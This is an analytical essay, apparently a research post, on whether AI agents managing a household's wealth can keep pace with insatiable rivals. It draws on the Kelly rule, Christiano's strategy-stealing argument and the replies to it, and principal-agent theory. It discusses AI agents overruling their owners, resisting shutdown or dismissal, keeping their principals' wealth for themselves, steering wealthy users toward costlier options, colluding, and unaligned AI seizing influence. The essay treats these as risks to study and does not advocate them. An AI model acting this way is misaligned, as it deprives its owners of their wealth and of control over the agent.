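The portfolio half of the rule is known as the Kelly rule, after John Kelly, who published it in 1956. Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time, and someone will take bets on it at even odds, as often as you like. If you bet a fraction f of your money on heads each time, your wealth grows per bet by an average of

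0.6 · log(1 + f) + 0.4 · log(1 − f).

This is highest at f = 0.2. If 60 out of 100 tosses come up heads, betting 20% each time multiplies your money by about 7.5. Betting 10% multiplies it by 4.5. Betting 40% leaves you with 78% of what you started with, even though the odds favor you on every toss. At that bet size, the losses outweigh the more frequent wins. A 40% gain followed by a 40% loss turns 100 into 84.

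You can get the same result by putting 60% of your money on heads and 40% on tails each time, to match the true probabilities. In a real market the odds depend on what other people bet, but Blume and Easley's winning rule has the same form. *Survival investment strategies in a continuous-time market model with competition* (2018) covers a more general setting. It finds that an investor whose strategy survives achieves the highest long-run growth rate in the market, and that all surviving strategies stay close to one another.

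People with limited wants would not choose the Kelly bet for themselves. With a curvature of 3, the best bet on this coin is about 7% of one's money, and 60 heads in 100 tosses would only triple that money. High curvature therefore makes a household accumulate less, both because it spends more and because it invests more cautiously. An agent that follows the Kelly rule would also avoid the loss from cautious investing, but the household would have to tolerate large swings in its surplus. That should be easier for people who can live on a small part of their fund.

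Wanting more without limit doesn't lead to the Kelly bet either. Someone with a curvature of 0, such as the utilitarian who values a billion galaxies a billion times as much as one, maximises the average outcome by betting everything on every toss, which leaves a 0.6% chance of having any money after ten tosses. But there may be many such gamblers. Out of a thousand, about six would get through ten tosses, each with 1,024 times their stake, while a Kelly bettor with six heads and four tails would have about 1.2 times theirs. The six will also go broke if they keep playing, but they could stop, or use the money to change the game. A household with a Kelly agent can expect to outgrow any particular gambler in the long run, though the luckiest gambler may be richer at times.

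Following the owner's preferences more closely can make an agent worse at preserving the owner's wealth. Blume and Easley describe a model by Dutta and Radner in which firms maximise the expected discounted dividends they pay their owners. These firms almost surely fail in finite time, whereas firms that follow other rules have a chance of lasting for ever. After long enough, practically all the surviving firms will be firms that did not maximise profits. An agent told to do whatever its owner would most enjoy could fail in the same way, by paying out too much.

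Rational savers can also lose out when markets don't offer a way to trade on every risk. *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?* (Blume and Easley, 2006) shows that accurate beliefs no longer guarantee survival in such markets. In one case from their later survey, irrationally optimistic buyers push up the price of an asset, sensible people respond by buying less and consuming more, and the optimists end up with the wealth because they saved more. An agent with orders to keep saving wouldn't cut back like this, but it would be buying overpriced assets to defend a share of wealth. A household that cared only about its own consumption would be right to refuse to do that.

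The portfolio rule may not need much skill. Blume and Easley describe models in which everyone saves at the same rate and one trader divides wealth between assets according to their expected relative payoffs. That trader drives out all the others, unless another trader ends up holding a slice of the whole market. Someone who holds such a slice earns the average return for investors, so their investment choices alone don't reduce their share. Ordinary savers can already approximate such a slice with an index fund.

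The theoretical case that delegation can help a household keep pace with insatiable rivals is fairly strong, but it doesn't show that the household would get ahead of them. If the rivals use the same rule and earn the same returns, the household's share stays roughly where it was after the one-time loss. The share could grow only if the rivals save less, make worse bets or pay more in fees.

### Everything else that can happen to a fortune

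Ramsey acknowledged that his calculations assumed no later generation would selfishly consume the savings and no misfortune would destroy them. He considered the omission of wars and earthquakes the most serious, because they destroy the capital as well as the income from it, and assuming a low rate of interest doesn't account for the lost capital.

Theft and confiscation could be worse for delegated wealth than for other wealth. Suppose that households which pay little attention to their funds face an extra 1% chance each year of losing everything. After 100 years, only 37% of them would still have their funds. As a group, they would lose share about as fast as if they had all spent an extra 1% of their wealth every year. The models leave out this risk because they assume that ownership is secure.

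These models hold politics fixed. Bouché and Pakhnin show that taxes and public debt can change who holds capital, but nobody in their model votes or lobbies. In reality, an owner of half the economy could try to rewrite the tax code, and everyone else could try to tax that owner. A household that kept its 80% by reinvesting might still lose most of it to new taxes in a single government budget.

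The models also leave out agents who invest on an owner's behalf. Owners invest their own wealth, so nobody can take a cut or disobey. Fees would be easy to add, since they work like a proportional draw. Disobedience would be harder, because an agent that follows the growth rule perfectly for 50 years may be the one with the most to gain from keeping the proceeds.

A contented household has little reason to check on its agent. In year 50 the agent could keep 11,873 of the 11,893 for itself and still pay the household 2 a year from the remaining 20.

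## The argument that a loyal agent can copy any rival's strategy

The savers in those models invested their own money. A household that delegates needs an agent that can grow its fund as well as a selfish agent would grow its own. In *The strategy-stealing assumption*, Paul Christiano (2019) argues that it is reasonable to expect loyal agents to keep up in this way by default. Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, was writing about humanity as a whole and AI systems with goals nobody intended. His reasoning carries over to households because it rests on the idea that a loyal agent can do whatever a selfish one does and hand over the proceeds.

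The name "strategy-stealing" comes from game theory. In noughts and crosses, the second player can't have a strategy that always wins. If there were one, the first player could make any opening move and then use that strategy to win, since an extra mark on the board never hurts. The first player wouldn't need to learn the strategy from the opponent.

### Ninety-nine groups and one AI

Suppose an unaligned AI, one that pursues goals its makers didn't intend, controls 1% of the world's resources and humans control the other 99%. Christiano asks whether at least 99% of the universe's resources might end up going to things humans like. The argument that they would comes from Jessica Taylor's *Strategies for coalitions in unit-sum games*. Each player in these games chooses an action and gets a share of a prize, and the shares add up to one. The games are symmetric, so if two players swap actions,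 they swap shares and the other players' shares stay the same.

The humans can be divided into 99 groups, each the same size as the AI. Each group follows the AI's strategy but makes any random choices independently. Nothing then distinguishes the AI from any one group, so each of the 100 can expect a 1% share, and the humans together can expect 99%. This works however clever the AI's strategy is. It also works if nobody knows some important fact about the world, because that fact affects all 100 equally.

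In general, a coalition with at least (k − 1)/k of the players, where k is a whole number above 1, can expect at least (k − 1)/k of the prize. A coalition whose size falls between two of these fractions may get a smaller share of the prize than its share of the players. For example, five people start with $2 each and pick red or blue. Everyone on the larger side then pays $1 to each person on the smaller side. Two of the five are allies and always pick different colours. The other three together lose $3 if they all pick the same colour and $1 if they split two and one, so they start with $6 of the $10 and end with at most $5. Two of them can copy the allies by picking different colours, but the third has nobody to pair with.

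Minorities have no useful guarantee. In one of Taylor's games, everyone names a number, say from 1 to 1,000, and those who name the most popular one split the prize. A majority that secretly agrees on a random number always wins, while an outsider has a one-in-a-thousand chance of matching it. Each player in these theorems stands for an equal amount of power, so in an economy a player would be a dollar, not a person. Most people in Bain and Bongiorno's survey had modest wants, but being more numerous won't help them if the minority who want more own most of the wealth.

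The majority also has to know what to copy. If a rival gets rich from the only lithium mine in a region, the household's agent can't mine there too. It has to copy the rival's way of turning its circumstances into resources, and Taylor says it isn't obvious how to infer such a method from another agent's behaviour. Christiano's partial answer is that the loyal agent can use whatever procedure the rival used to find its plans, instead of watching the rival and imitating it. A rival can't prevent this by keeping its plans secret. But the household needs an agent that is as good at planning as the rival.

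The argument must therefore assume that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a similarly sized group of humans has an analogous one that captures about as much *flexible* influence. Christiano calls influence flexible when "humans can decide later what to do with that influence". An AI that wants paperclips can start planning paperclip factories today, while people who don't know what they will want in two hundred years can't plan for it in the same way. But an agent can start gathering money, land, computers and allies before they decide, because these are useful for almost any purpose. A household with limited wants is in much the same position, since it has no use for its surplus yet.

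Strategies for making money are the easiest to copy. A loyal AI can follow an unaligned one's strategy exactly, "except the money goes into the aligned AI's bank account instead". Other strategies are harder. Someone might get ahead by working mainly with people who share their values, and others can copy this only if their values are equally common. A parliament might have obscure rules that favour one faction. Christiano admits there is no clean argument for the assumption. He treats it as a plausible default and lists eleven ways it could fail.

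### Where copying breaks down

Christiano thinks the most important way the argument could fail is that people might not be able to build capable AI that is also loyal. If every very capable AI ends up working to make paperclips, building one is a good plan only for someone who wants paperclips. In the discussion below the essay, he adds a worry about people who hand their resources to an unaligned AI that "seemed like a good idea at the time". This would be worse for a household than not delegating. A household with $10 million in a low-return account slowly loses share to its rivals, and giving that money to an unaligned agent would create a new rival with $10 million.

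Rohin Shah, another commenter, thinks that humans who controlled 99% of resources would probably keep that share if they had solved this problem and weren't fighting each other. But Shah mostly worries that people will fail to solve it and deploy unaligned AI anyway, and expects that the AI would then get most of the resources. So the argument is reassuring only if people have already solved this problem, which is the hardest part.

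Institutions can be disloyal too. If it is easier to build an effective organisation around some goals than others, those goals will gain influence. For example, it is probably easier to run an investment company for this quarter's returns than for what its clients' grandchildren will need. Christiano is less worried about this than about AI, because institutions have been poor at pursuing ends of their own. A company with 10,000 people may be much smarter than any one of them, but it uses most of its influence to pay wages and dividends. This is somewhat reassuring about today's companies, but less so about a trust run entirely by AI systems, which would have no staff to pay and perhaps only one inattentive beneficiary.

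An owner's descendants may also want different things from the owner. A sixteenth-century noble with very specific wishes for the future had no good way to make later generations carry them out, while one who trusted later generations only had to wait. Christiano mostly sides with the trusting noble. He also thinks there is a good chance that machines will make most decisions within 60 years, which would make handing control to the next generation optional. An owner could then have an agent carry out fixed instructions indefinitely, even if the heirs disliked them.

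Another problem is that humans are fragile. An AI that cares only about paperclips can threaten to release an engineered plague. An agent that works for a household can't credibly make the same threat, because the plague would kill the household too. The agent also needs the household alive to find out what its members want. Christiano notes that the asymmetry could run the other way, since machines depend on complicated infrastructure. He thinks that in an extreme case an agent could put people into cold storage and revive them later, although most people would be very unhappy with a world where that was necessary.

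If an agent does whatever its owners want, a rival can redirect it by changing what they want, without having to hurt them. The agent could protect its owners by cutting them off from everyone else, but most people want to keep talking to other people.

Recklessness is harder to copy safely. Suppose a group with 1% of the world's resources can double its share by running an experiment that has a 1% chance of killing everyone. If the group cares only about its expected share, it should run the experiment, because that share rises from 1% to 1.98%. But if all 100 groups do the same, nobody's share rises, and the chance that anyone survives falls to about 37%. Taylor's theorem does not account for this kind of loss because the prize in it never shrinks. Lukas Finnveden, commenting on the essay, points out that small groups have less reason than large ones to avoid such risks, since they have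 less to lose.

Christiano doesn't think accidental extinction matters much by comparison, because it seems much easier to kill everyone on purpose. When another commenter, Wei Dai, replied that some people do want an empty universe, for example to end suffering, Christiano agreed that such people would have an advantage.

The argument can fail because people spend resources on things other than long-run influence, and this is the failure most closely related to limited wants. In Christiano's example, an unaligned AI that starts with 1% of resources ends up with about 10% of the influence over the long-run future. That is roughly the result if the AI devotes everything to the long run and people devote a tenth of their 99%, since 1/(1 + 9.9) is about 9%. Christiano replies that the AI gets this advantage only once, because after people set aside what they want to consume, the rest can grow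 as fast as the AI's resources.

This reply holds for a household that spends a fixed amount, because its loss of share levels off, but not for one that spends 2% of its wealth every year and so keeps losing share. Dai calls the reply "too glib" for another reason. If people would later wish they had cared more about the long run, even a one-time loss could deprive them of much of the value the universe might have had for them. Christiano answers that he too worries about people not understanding or caring about the long-run future. Losing nine percentage points matters little to a household that only ever wants a quiet life, but it is more serious for anyone whose unspent wealth might have gone to a cause that can always use more.

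### Present wishes and considered wishes

Dai's main objection is that the kind of loyalty Christiano wants puts AI systems at a disadvantage. Christiano wants them to be corrigible, which roughly means that they keep people informed and in control and let people correct them or switch them off. Dai argues that people make many mistakes compared with an ideal strategist who pursues their true goals. An agent that goes along with its owner's mistakes will do worse than one that works out the owner's true goals and pursues them directly, especially when rivals are looking for mistakes to exploit. Some good strategies may also be too subtle for the owner to understand, and an agent that needs the owner to understand its strategy can't use them.

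Christiano replies that the instructions he has in mind are closer to "make me money" than to a narrow order such as starting a car company. The agent would also have to keep its owner in control of the company and its profits. An agent with such broad instructions can choose strategies its owner would never have thought of.

Dai still objects that Christiano's earlier writing described much more limited agents, such as one that learns its user wants an appointment on Tuesday without inconveniencing anyone. Dai suspects Christiano of assuming that agents follow their users' narrow wishes when he argues that they are safe, but broad wishes when he argues that they can compete. Christiano answers that the limited agents were steps in a training process. The system people finally used would learn from a still more capable one and follow what its user would want after reflection.

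That answer makes the agent more competitive, but it also lets the agent overrule its owner. Suppose a household tells its agent to stop reinvesting and buy a farm. The agent predicts that, on reflection, the household would rather let the fund grow for another twenty years. If the agent follows those considered wishes, it refuses. Dai raises the same problem about the off switch. An agent might resist being switched off if it believes, rightly or wrongly, that its owner would on reflection want it to keep running.

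Christiano distinguishes corrigibility from serving people's considered wishes. One of those wishes is to stay in control, and an agent that understands people would respect it. He adds that it may be wise to make agents accept correction in every case, even where their owners would on reflection prefer otherwise, because that is more robust. This is a significant concession, because an agent that always accepts correction will sometimes accept a bad one, while a rival that accepts none will not.

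He also acknowledges that he used "narrow" and "short-term" interchangeably in an earlier post, after first denying it, and that agents trained only on narrow wishes are probably not both loyal and competitive. He still thinks the main danger is that the AI won't be trying to do the right thing at all. Dai says that the distinction between narrow and short-term wishes clears up a lot, and accepts that corrigibility doesn't simply mean serving considered wishes. But the agent then also has to learn how its owner would want to reflect, and to model the right person accurately from the start. Dai doesn't think anyone has shown that either is easy.

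Elsewhere in the discussion, Christiano argues that an owner who expects the rival's resources to be more useful would want the agent to gather the same kind, so the agent can do this without disobeying. Dai replies that knowing the rival's resources are more useful may not help, and compares the owner to someone playing chess against a superhuman AI. The player can see that the opponent is getting better positions, but can do nothing about it except hand every move to another AI that plays directly to win. Christiano did not respond to this example.

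Dai's chess example is less worrying for a household that wants money than for one with complicated aims, because the first can see whether the fund grew by 5% without understanding the trades. The household will find it harder to check whether it still controls the agent. Christiano himself says that the user "can't even tell whether they are in control", which is why he thinks the agent has to interpret the wish for control as its owner would on reflection. The household would then have to trust the agent to judge whether the agent is still under control.

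### Rivals that want growth for its own sake

Even a perfectly loyal and capable agent might lose to a rival that doesn't mind waste. An AI that wants paperclips and an agent that works for a household both want resources to use for something else, so neither wants to waste them. But a rival that values only growth, sometimes called a locust, would burn an entire galaxy to reach the next one slightly sooner.

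Suppose two parties each own half of one galaxy and compete for a second. Each burns part of what it owns as fuel, and they divide the new galaxy in proportion to the fuel they burn. If the first party burns x and the second burns y, the first ends up with

0.5 − x + x/(x + y)

galaxies. If both want galaxies to use, each does best by burning 0.25. They split the new galaxy evenly and end up with 0.75 each. They would both do better to agree to burn nothing, since each would then have a full galaxy.

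If the second party is instead a locust that cares only about the new galaxy, it burns all 0.5 of what it owns. The first party's best response is to burn about 0.21, which gets it 29% of the new galaxy and a total of 0.59. If it copied the locust and burned everything, it would get half of the new galaxy but keep nothing of the old one, for a total of only 0.5. The extra territory it gained by copying would be worth less to its principal than the extra resources it burned.

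The two could still make a deal if the locust burns fuel only to gain territory. It would lose nothing by taking 71% of the new galaxy without a race, and the first party would then have 0.79. The deal would save the fuel, but the locust would still get most of the new galaxy. If the locust likes burning things for its own sake, a deal may be impossible. Two ordinary rivals can agree to stop an arms race because both would rather spend the money on other things, but a rival that wants weapons for their own sake has no such reason to agree.

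How much this matters depends on whether a locust gains territory by wasting resources. It may gain little if its probes already travel at close to the speed of light. Accelerating a probe to 99% of light speed takes about six times the energy contained in its mass (E = mc²), and 99.9% takes about 21 times. The faster probe would reach a star ten light-years away about a month sooner. A locust could instead send more probes, or send warships with them, which is less clearly pointless.

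*Space races* (Sandberg 2018) calculates limits on fast settlement from the energy and matter that probes need and from the danger of hitting dust between the stars. It finds that expanding slowly nearby, then using the resources gained there to go far at high speed, is effective. That favours a builder that saves over one that uses up everything at the start. But it also finds that when two groups from the same species race and can see what the other is doing, the group with more resources completely preempts the other. If so, a party whose one-time consumption left it with 49% of the resources at the start of the race might end up with nothing, whereas in an ordinary economy it would just have stayed slightly poorer.

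A loyal agent could reduce the problem by behaving like a locust until the race is over. Its instructions to serve its principal afterwards would add almost nothing to the weight of a probe. This tiny handicap would have limited time to add up, because the expansion of the universe carries distant galaxies out of reach and would eventually end the race. Once no unclaimed galaxies were left within reach, the agent would have no reason to burn the last ones it had reached. The principal would have to tolerate the waste until then, and the agent would have to stop once the race ended.

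The agent could stop only if it could defend what it had. Defence might take few resources, since an attacker has to bring everything across light-years of empty space. But the most efficient structures for using a star's energy might be huge and slow to move, and if they were easy to destroy, the agent would have to keep building weapons for as long as the locust did. Nobody knows which is true. On Earth, a household depends on courts and police for the same protection, so a rival that puts everything into growth becomes much more dangerous if it can buy the courts.

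A rival willing to lie, bribe or exploit people can also have an advantage, because a household that forbids its agent to use those methods gives up whatever they would have earned. Governments can shrink this advantage by punishing such conduct, and they might also ban AI systems that value growth for its own sake. To enforce that ban everywhere, a government would need a lot of power over anyone who builds AI, and it could use the same power to seize the household's fund.

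### Whether values can survive competition

Long competition can produce survivors that do more than consume and spread as fast as possible. Plankton compete about as fiercely as anything alive, in water that looks much the same everywhere, yet no single species has replaced all the others. When one species becomes very common, others do well by exploiting its weaknesses, which biologists call frequency-dependent selection. Humans also evolved under hard competition, and they developed affection, loyalty and a sense of fairness, probably because groups that cooperated tended to beat those that didn't. Many competing AI systems might develop trust, reputations and rules against cheating for the same reason.

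This is a reasonable argument against the idea that competition must leave only identical agents devoted to growth. It is a weaker reason to expect anything like human kindness. People follow rules such as "don't steal" partly because they can't calculate when stealing would be safe. A sufficiently capable AI might be able to, and would then cooperate only while it benefited from doing so. AI systems might also have little need for trust, because they could inspect each other's workings or merge.

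AI systems that cooperate with one another would not have to include people. Humans cooperate on a huge scale, but most other species have not benefited. If nobody needed anything from a household, it could lose its fund even while AI systems kept every promise they made to each other.

The strategy-stealing assumption holds only if competition stops favouring some values over others, so that agents compete in the same way and differ only in what they do with their winnings. The survival of some recognisable values is not enough. There is a general reason to doubt that competition will ever be quite this neutral. To keep growing, an agent has to build successors, such as an improved version of itself or a copy that runs a distant branch. A loyal agent must make sure that each successor still serves its principal, while an agent willing to let any successor gain power, whatever its goals,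 can skip the checks and try riskier designs.

If checking reduces the household fund's annual growth rate by one percentage point, the fund will be 61% the size of an otherwise identical rival's after 50 years, and 37% after 100. Unlike the household's fixed draw, this cost grows with the fund, so the household keeps losing share.

Computers could easily preserve the exact wording of a household's wishes for an extremely long time by comparing several copies of an instruction and correcting any errors. But a more capable successor isn't a copy of the old system, so it could interpret "serve this family" differently even if its designers left the instruction intact. The governments that police their citizens' beliefs most strictly have not become the most powerful, which suggests that preventing drift has been a substantial disadvantage so far.

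However, an AI whose goal is to make paperclips has to check its successors just as carefully as the household's agent does, because a successor with a different goal wouldn't pursue that one. Checking therefore puts the household's agent at a disadvantage only against rivals that don't care what their successors want.

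## Contract theory on what an owner loses to an agent

A perfectly loyal agent would pass on everything it earned. Contract theory, the branch of economics that studies how people get others to act for them, usually assumes that agents have their own interests and that owners can't see everything the agents do. Economists use it to work out how much owners lose as a result.

### An owner and a fund manager

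*Theory of the Firm* (Jensen and Meckling, 1976) gives the standard account, which defines agency costs as the sum of what the owner spends on monitoring the agent, what the agent spends on guaranteeing good behaviour (bonding), and the residual loss. The residual loss is what the owner still loses because the agent's decisions differ from those that would be best for the owner.

The main example is an entrepreneur who sells part of a firm and keeps running it. While they own the whole firm, they buy a thicker office carpet only if it is worth its full price to them. After they sell 5% of the shares, each dollar the firm spends costs them only 95 cents. They then start buying things that they value at 95 cents on the dollar, and the temptation grows as their stake shrinks.

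The same reasoning applies to a household that hires a manager for its $10 million fund. Suppose the fund would earn $500,000 a year if the manager spent none of it on personal comforts, and the manager's only pay is a share a of the profit. Suppose also that once the manager has spent F dollars of the fund's money on comforts, one more dollar of them is worth 10,000/F dollars to the manager. The manager stops when that equals a, the cost to them of another dollar of lost profit, so

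F = 10,000/a.

With a 10% share, the manager spends $100,000 on comforts and the household gets 90% of the remaining $400,000, or $360,000. If the household raises the share to 20%, spending on comforts falls to $50,000, but the household gets only 80% of the remaining $450,000, which is again $360,000. A share of about 14% leaves the household with the most, about $369,000. Incentive pay reduces the waste, but the household has to give the manager part of the profit.

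Comforts are an example of hidden action, which economists call moral hazard. Jensen and Meckling think lost effort is probably more serious, because a manager with a small stake may avoid promising ventures that take a lot of effort to learn about. Lost effort is also harder to detect. Suppose luck typically moves the fund's yearly return by five percentage points either way, and a lazy manager lowers it by one point. The household would need about a hundred years of results before that shortfall was twice the typical error in the average return.

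The other standard problem is hidden information, or adverse selection. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) defines it as a situation where the agent knows something about itself before it is hired that the principal can't observe. For example, a manager may apply for a job knowing they are mediocre when the employer can't tell.

Monitoring can help with both problems. If an auditor who charges $20,000 can hold the comforts to $40,000, a household that pays its manager 10% of profit ends up with $394,000 instead of $360,000. Jensen and Meckling expect owners to keep buying supervision until another dollar of it saves them less than a dollar. The manager might even offer to pay for the audit to win the job.

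Part of the household's loss is an agency rent, a gain to the manager beyond the pay they would need to take the job. The rest is waste, which adds to nobody's wealth. A manager who skips a good investment to go home early might cost the household $100,000 and gain only a free afternoon. The difference matters over a long period because an agent can save its rents and become a rival.

### Why a contented owner is a weak monitor

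Jensen and Meckling assume that outside owners care about a firm only for what it adds to their wealth. They don't consider owners who already have enough, but their reasoning suggests what would happen to such owners.

Diminishing returns discourage monitoring because it takes a household's time as well as its money. Somebody in the household has to choose the auditor, read the report and perhaps have an unpleasant conversation with the manager. As the fund grows, an extra dollar becomes worth less to the household, but its time doesn't. If monitoring cost only money, the household would still gain by paying $20,000 to save $54,000, because a dollar spent is worth as little to it as a dollar saved.

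Suppose the household would spend a weekend on the accounts to prevent a loss of $1,000, but not a smaller one. Its fund then grows from $10 million to $100 million, and its spending also grows tenfold. With a curvature of 1, an extra dollar is now worth a tenth as much to the household, so the weekend is worthwhile only if it saves at least $10,000, which is still 0.01% of the fund. With a curvature of 3, an extra dollar is worth a thousandth as much, so the threshold rises to $1 million, or 1% of the fund. A household at its bliss point would not give up the weekend to prevent a loss of spare money of any size.

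Jensen and Meckling open their paper with a passage in which Adam Smith compares company directors to "the stewards of a rich man", who consider small sums beneath their master's honour and so excuse themselves from watching them. Jensen and Meckling also expect agency costs to be higher when a manager is costly to replace. A contented household would find comparing managers a chore, so its manager could take quite a lot before the household started looking for another.

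An AI agent might lead a rich owner to overpay without intending to. *Et Tu, Brute?* (2026) uses the term "adversarial delegation" for cases where a personal AI agent recommends more expensive options once it infers that its user is wealthy, even if the user has told it not to.

The household could arrange its monitoring while it still cares about the money, and pay an auditor a share of whatever it recovers. The auditor could be another AI system. Hadfield and Koh's *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) suggests that AI agents may be better than people at monitoring other AI agents, which can act too fast for people to follow and may find ways to cheat that people can't detect. But the household would then have two agents to worry about. Hadfield and Koh also warn that copies of the same agent may make the same mistakes, so an auditor built on the manager's model could miss the manager's mistakes.

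### Whether AI agents respond to pay

Much of contract theory is about shirking, because most people dislike work to some degree. Hadfield and Koh note that designers could in principle build AI agents with no inclination to shirk. But designers can't specify everything they want an agent to do, just as two parties can't write a contract that covers every situation, and nobody can be sure what goals a system has after training.

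*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies Jensen and Meckling's three costs to AI agents and concludes that incentive pay "has no purchase" on them. The owner still loses, partly because the agent acts on information the owner never sees, such as a seller's web page. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) argues instead that a contract can motivate an agent if designers build the agent to respond to it. For example, the agent's conduct could affect how long it stays in its post, how much memory it keeps and its reputation. This might make it work harder for its owner, but an agent that values its post also has a reason to resist dismissal.

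If the household rents its agent, the firm that supplies it certainly responds to money. *Contracting for LLM Delegation* (2026) studies a principal who sees only the final output, while the agent chooses which model to run and how much computation to use. Under a linear contract, which pays a fixed sum plus a share of the result, the agent switches to a better model once its share passes a threshold. Suppose the better model costs $30 more to run and adds $200 to the household's expected gain. A supplier that pays the extra $30 itself will use the better model only if its share of the gain is above 15%.

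A household that owns its agent outright doesn't have to worry about a supplier cutting corners in this way. It still bears the residual loss if the agent misunderstands the household or has picked up the wrong goals, and no pay scheme can be relied on to fix that.

### When the manager's skill is scarce

A good manager can also keep the benefit of their skill without cheating anyone. *Mutual Fund Flows and Performance in Rational Markets* (Berk and Green, 2004) models fund managers who differ in ability but hide nothing and never shirk. At first nobody, including the managers themselves, knows how good each manager is, and everyone learns from the results.

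In this model, a manager's skill runs into diminishing returns. Good ideas are limited and large trades push prices the wrong way, so costs per dollar rise as the fund grows. Investors add money as long as they expect to do better than in an index fund with the same risk. They stop when

expected skill = cost per dollar + fee,

where skill is the return above the index before costs and fees.

Suppose a manager can beat the index by 4% before costs and fees, costs rise by 1% of assets for each $1 billion in the fund, and the fee is 1%. Investors keep adding money until the fund reaches $3 billion. Costs then use up 3% and the fee takes the remaining 1%, so investors expect only the index return, while the manager collects $30 million a year. If investors conclude after a good year that the manager can beat the index by 5%, the fund grows to $4 billion and the manager's income to $40 million,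 but investors still expect only the index return.

Many investors have money and few people have the skill, so competition between investors gives the whole reward to the skilled. The manager earns it without exploiting anyone's ignorance. Hiring an excellent manager therefore won't help the household outgrow a neighbour who buys the index. The manager has $30 million or $40 million a year to reinvest, so may gain share on both.

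In an earlier draft, Berk and Green (2002) fitted the model to data on how money moves between funds and how long funds survive. They found the data consistent with 80% of active managers having enough skill to earn back their fees. Farnsworth (2025), in *Mutual Fund Flows and Performance in Rational Markets (Revisited)*, argues that the model doesn't correctly account for changes in a fund's size caused by its own returns, and proposes another in which investors also compare managers with their peers. This criticism matters for predicting fund flows, but it doesn't obviously affect the point about who gets the reward for scarce skill.

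Suppose the household owns an AI system with the same 4% skill and uses it only on its own $10 million. Trading costs are negligible at that size, so the household earns about $400,000 a year more than it would from the index. But a seller would know that the system could earn tens of millions for a large fund and would price it accordingly, so the gains would go mostly to whoever built the system or bought it before others understood its value.

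If anyone can copy the system for almost nothing, the skill stops being scarce. All the copies look for the same bargains, and their combined trades use up the advantage. With the costs above and no fee, that happens once the copies together manage $4 billion. The household and its neighbour then both earn the index return, and competition pushes fees down towards the cost of running the software. This is close to ideal for the household because it only needs to keep up with its rivals.

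Other things might stay scarce, such as computer chips, private data, or the best model during the months before competitors match it. Hadfield and Koh point out that a firm can copy an improvement to all its agents at once, and that the agents' work generates data that can improve them further. They think this could concentrate production in a few large firms. The household could get part of those firms' profits only if they sold shares, and it would have to pay the market price.

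### Whether smarter agents take more

In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* (2019), the economist Robin Hanson argues that research on agency gives no reason to expect more intelligent agents to be more troublesome. He was responding to a scenario by Christiano in which AI systems get better at pursuing goals that are easy to measure, while people gradually lose control. Investors who want to do good, for example, end up "surrounded by advisors who manipulate them into thinking they've had an impact".

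Hanson takes this as a prediction of enormous agency rents. He replies that economists' models usually assume agents who reason perfectly, yet the rents in those models are typically modest. In these models, agents are harder to manage when their actions are hidden, results are noisy, few others could do the job, or they can easily coordinate with one another. Hanson guesses that rents grow roughly in proportion to activity, so an owner who gets twice as much done also loses about twice as much. He imagines a twelve-year-old who needs help managing a fortune or a kingdom, and suspects that the child does better, on average, with smarter advisers to choose from.

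Christiano answered that the models assume the principal reasons perfectly too. If an owner can't follow an argument that the agent finds easy, it is much as if the agent had hidden information. He also said his scenario doesn't need unusually large rents. Ordinary rents could make AI systems richer relative to people even while people got richer in absolute terms, much as China's growth can make Americans better off while reducing their relative power. The young king might be worse off if the king next door also got brilliant advisers, because both would have to leave more and more decisions to advisers they no longer understood.

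Both can be right about the same household. Suppose smarter agents raise the return on its fund from 5% to 10% a year but keep two percentage points, which they reinvest at 10%. After 50 years of continuous compounding, the household has about 55 times its original wealth, compared with 12 times under the old agents. But it owns only 37% of what its fund has produced, and the agents own the rest. A household that wants a quiet life should take this deal. One that worries about its wealth share might refuse it, although that won't help if its rivals accept.

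Hanson replied that only some kinds of hidden information cause trouble, mainly information about an agent's ability and effort, and that smarter agents don't obviously have more of that kind. He added that models with a limited principal and a perfectly rational agent do exist, and that they show no huge extra rents. When a reader asked for examples, he suggested three papers, but the reader objected that the principal in each was at least as rational as the agent.

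Hanson mentions 234,000 papers on principals and agents, but very few seem to model an owner who is less capable than the agent. Economists have had little reason to study that case, because they more often ask how a sophisticated firm treats naive customers or employees. Most models also assume that courts enforce the contract and that the owner knows every action open to the agent, so they can't show how likely an agent is to find a harmful action that its owner never thought of.

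In these models, smarter agents could take either more or less from an owner. Rents tend to rise when a task is complex and hard to monitor, and to fall when several agents compete for it. More capable AI could have both effects, because its work may be harder to check but the AI itself is easy to copy. An owner could hold an auction between nearly identical agents and hire the cheapest. The auction would fail if the agents colluded, which might be easier for copies of the same system than for human managers.

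### How much to hand over

An owner can benefit from an agent that isn't perfectly loyal. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Chari and colleagues, 2026) compares how accurate an agent's beliefs are, how closely its aims match the principal's, and what options it has that the principal lacks. The paper proves that if a principal is willing to hand over every possible decision, then on learning what the agent believes and wants, the principal must come to share its preferences, which is close to perfect alignment. Handing over a limited set of decisions can benefit the principal even if the agent's aims are noticeably different.

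In one of their examples, Alice can open a box that is equally likely to contain −$400, $25, $100 or $225. She leaves it shut because the average is −$12.50. Bob can rule out one of the three amounts that aren't in the box before choosing for her, but he is more cautious than she is about large sums. Herrmann and colleagues conclude that Alice should pay him a $50 fee to decide. That seems to be a mistake, because Bob's choices earn her at most about $23 on average, and even perfect use of his information would earn only $29. Their general point, that Alice can gain by hiring someone with a different attitude to risk, still holds at a lower fee. If Bob charged $10 and left the box shut whenever he was indifferent, she would gain about $13 on average.

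A household that tells its agent to hold listed shares and pay out $100,000 a year hands over a limited set of decisions. If it tells the agent to grow the fund by any means for a century, it comes much closer to handing over all of them. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes the agent's authority as a dial. Turning it up leaves the owner with less to review, but more can go wrong. A contented household will be tempted to turn it up because it would rather not spend time reviewing trades.

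### Leakage

Even modest rents could shrink the owners' share of wealth if agents save them. Suppose people own all the capital when AI systems take over most work. The owners can't tell in advance how much each new venture will be worth, so they can't set terms that capture the whole gain. Some of it goes to the AI agents that run the ventures, and the agents invest it. As the economy grows, the agents' wealth compounds until the original owners hold only a tiny share of a very large total, though they could still be far richer than at the start.

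On a strong version of this argument, owners can keep their position only if they capture 100% of the gains, because even a 1% leak compounds. How serious this is depends on the size of the leak. Suppose all capital earns a return r, agents keep a fraction k of the gains on the owners' capital, and everyone reinvests everything. Total wealth grows at rate r and the owners' wealth at (1 − k)r. If the economy has grown by a factor G, the owners' share is

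G^(1 − k)/G = G^(−k).

| Fraction of gains that agents keep | Owners' share after tenfold growth | After thousandfold growth | After millionfold growth |
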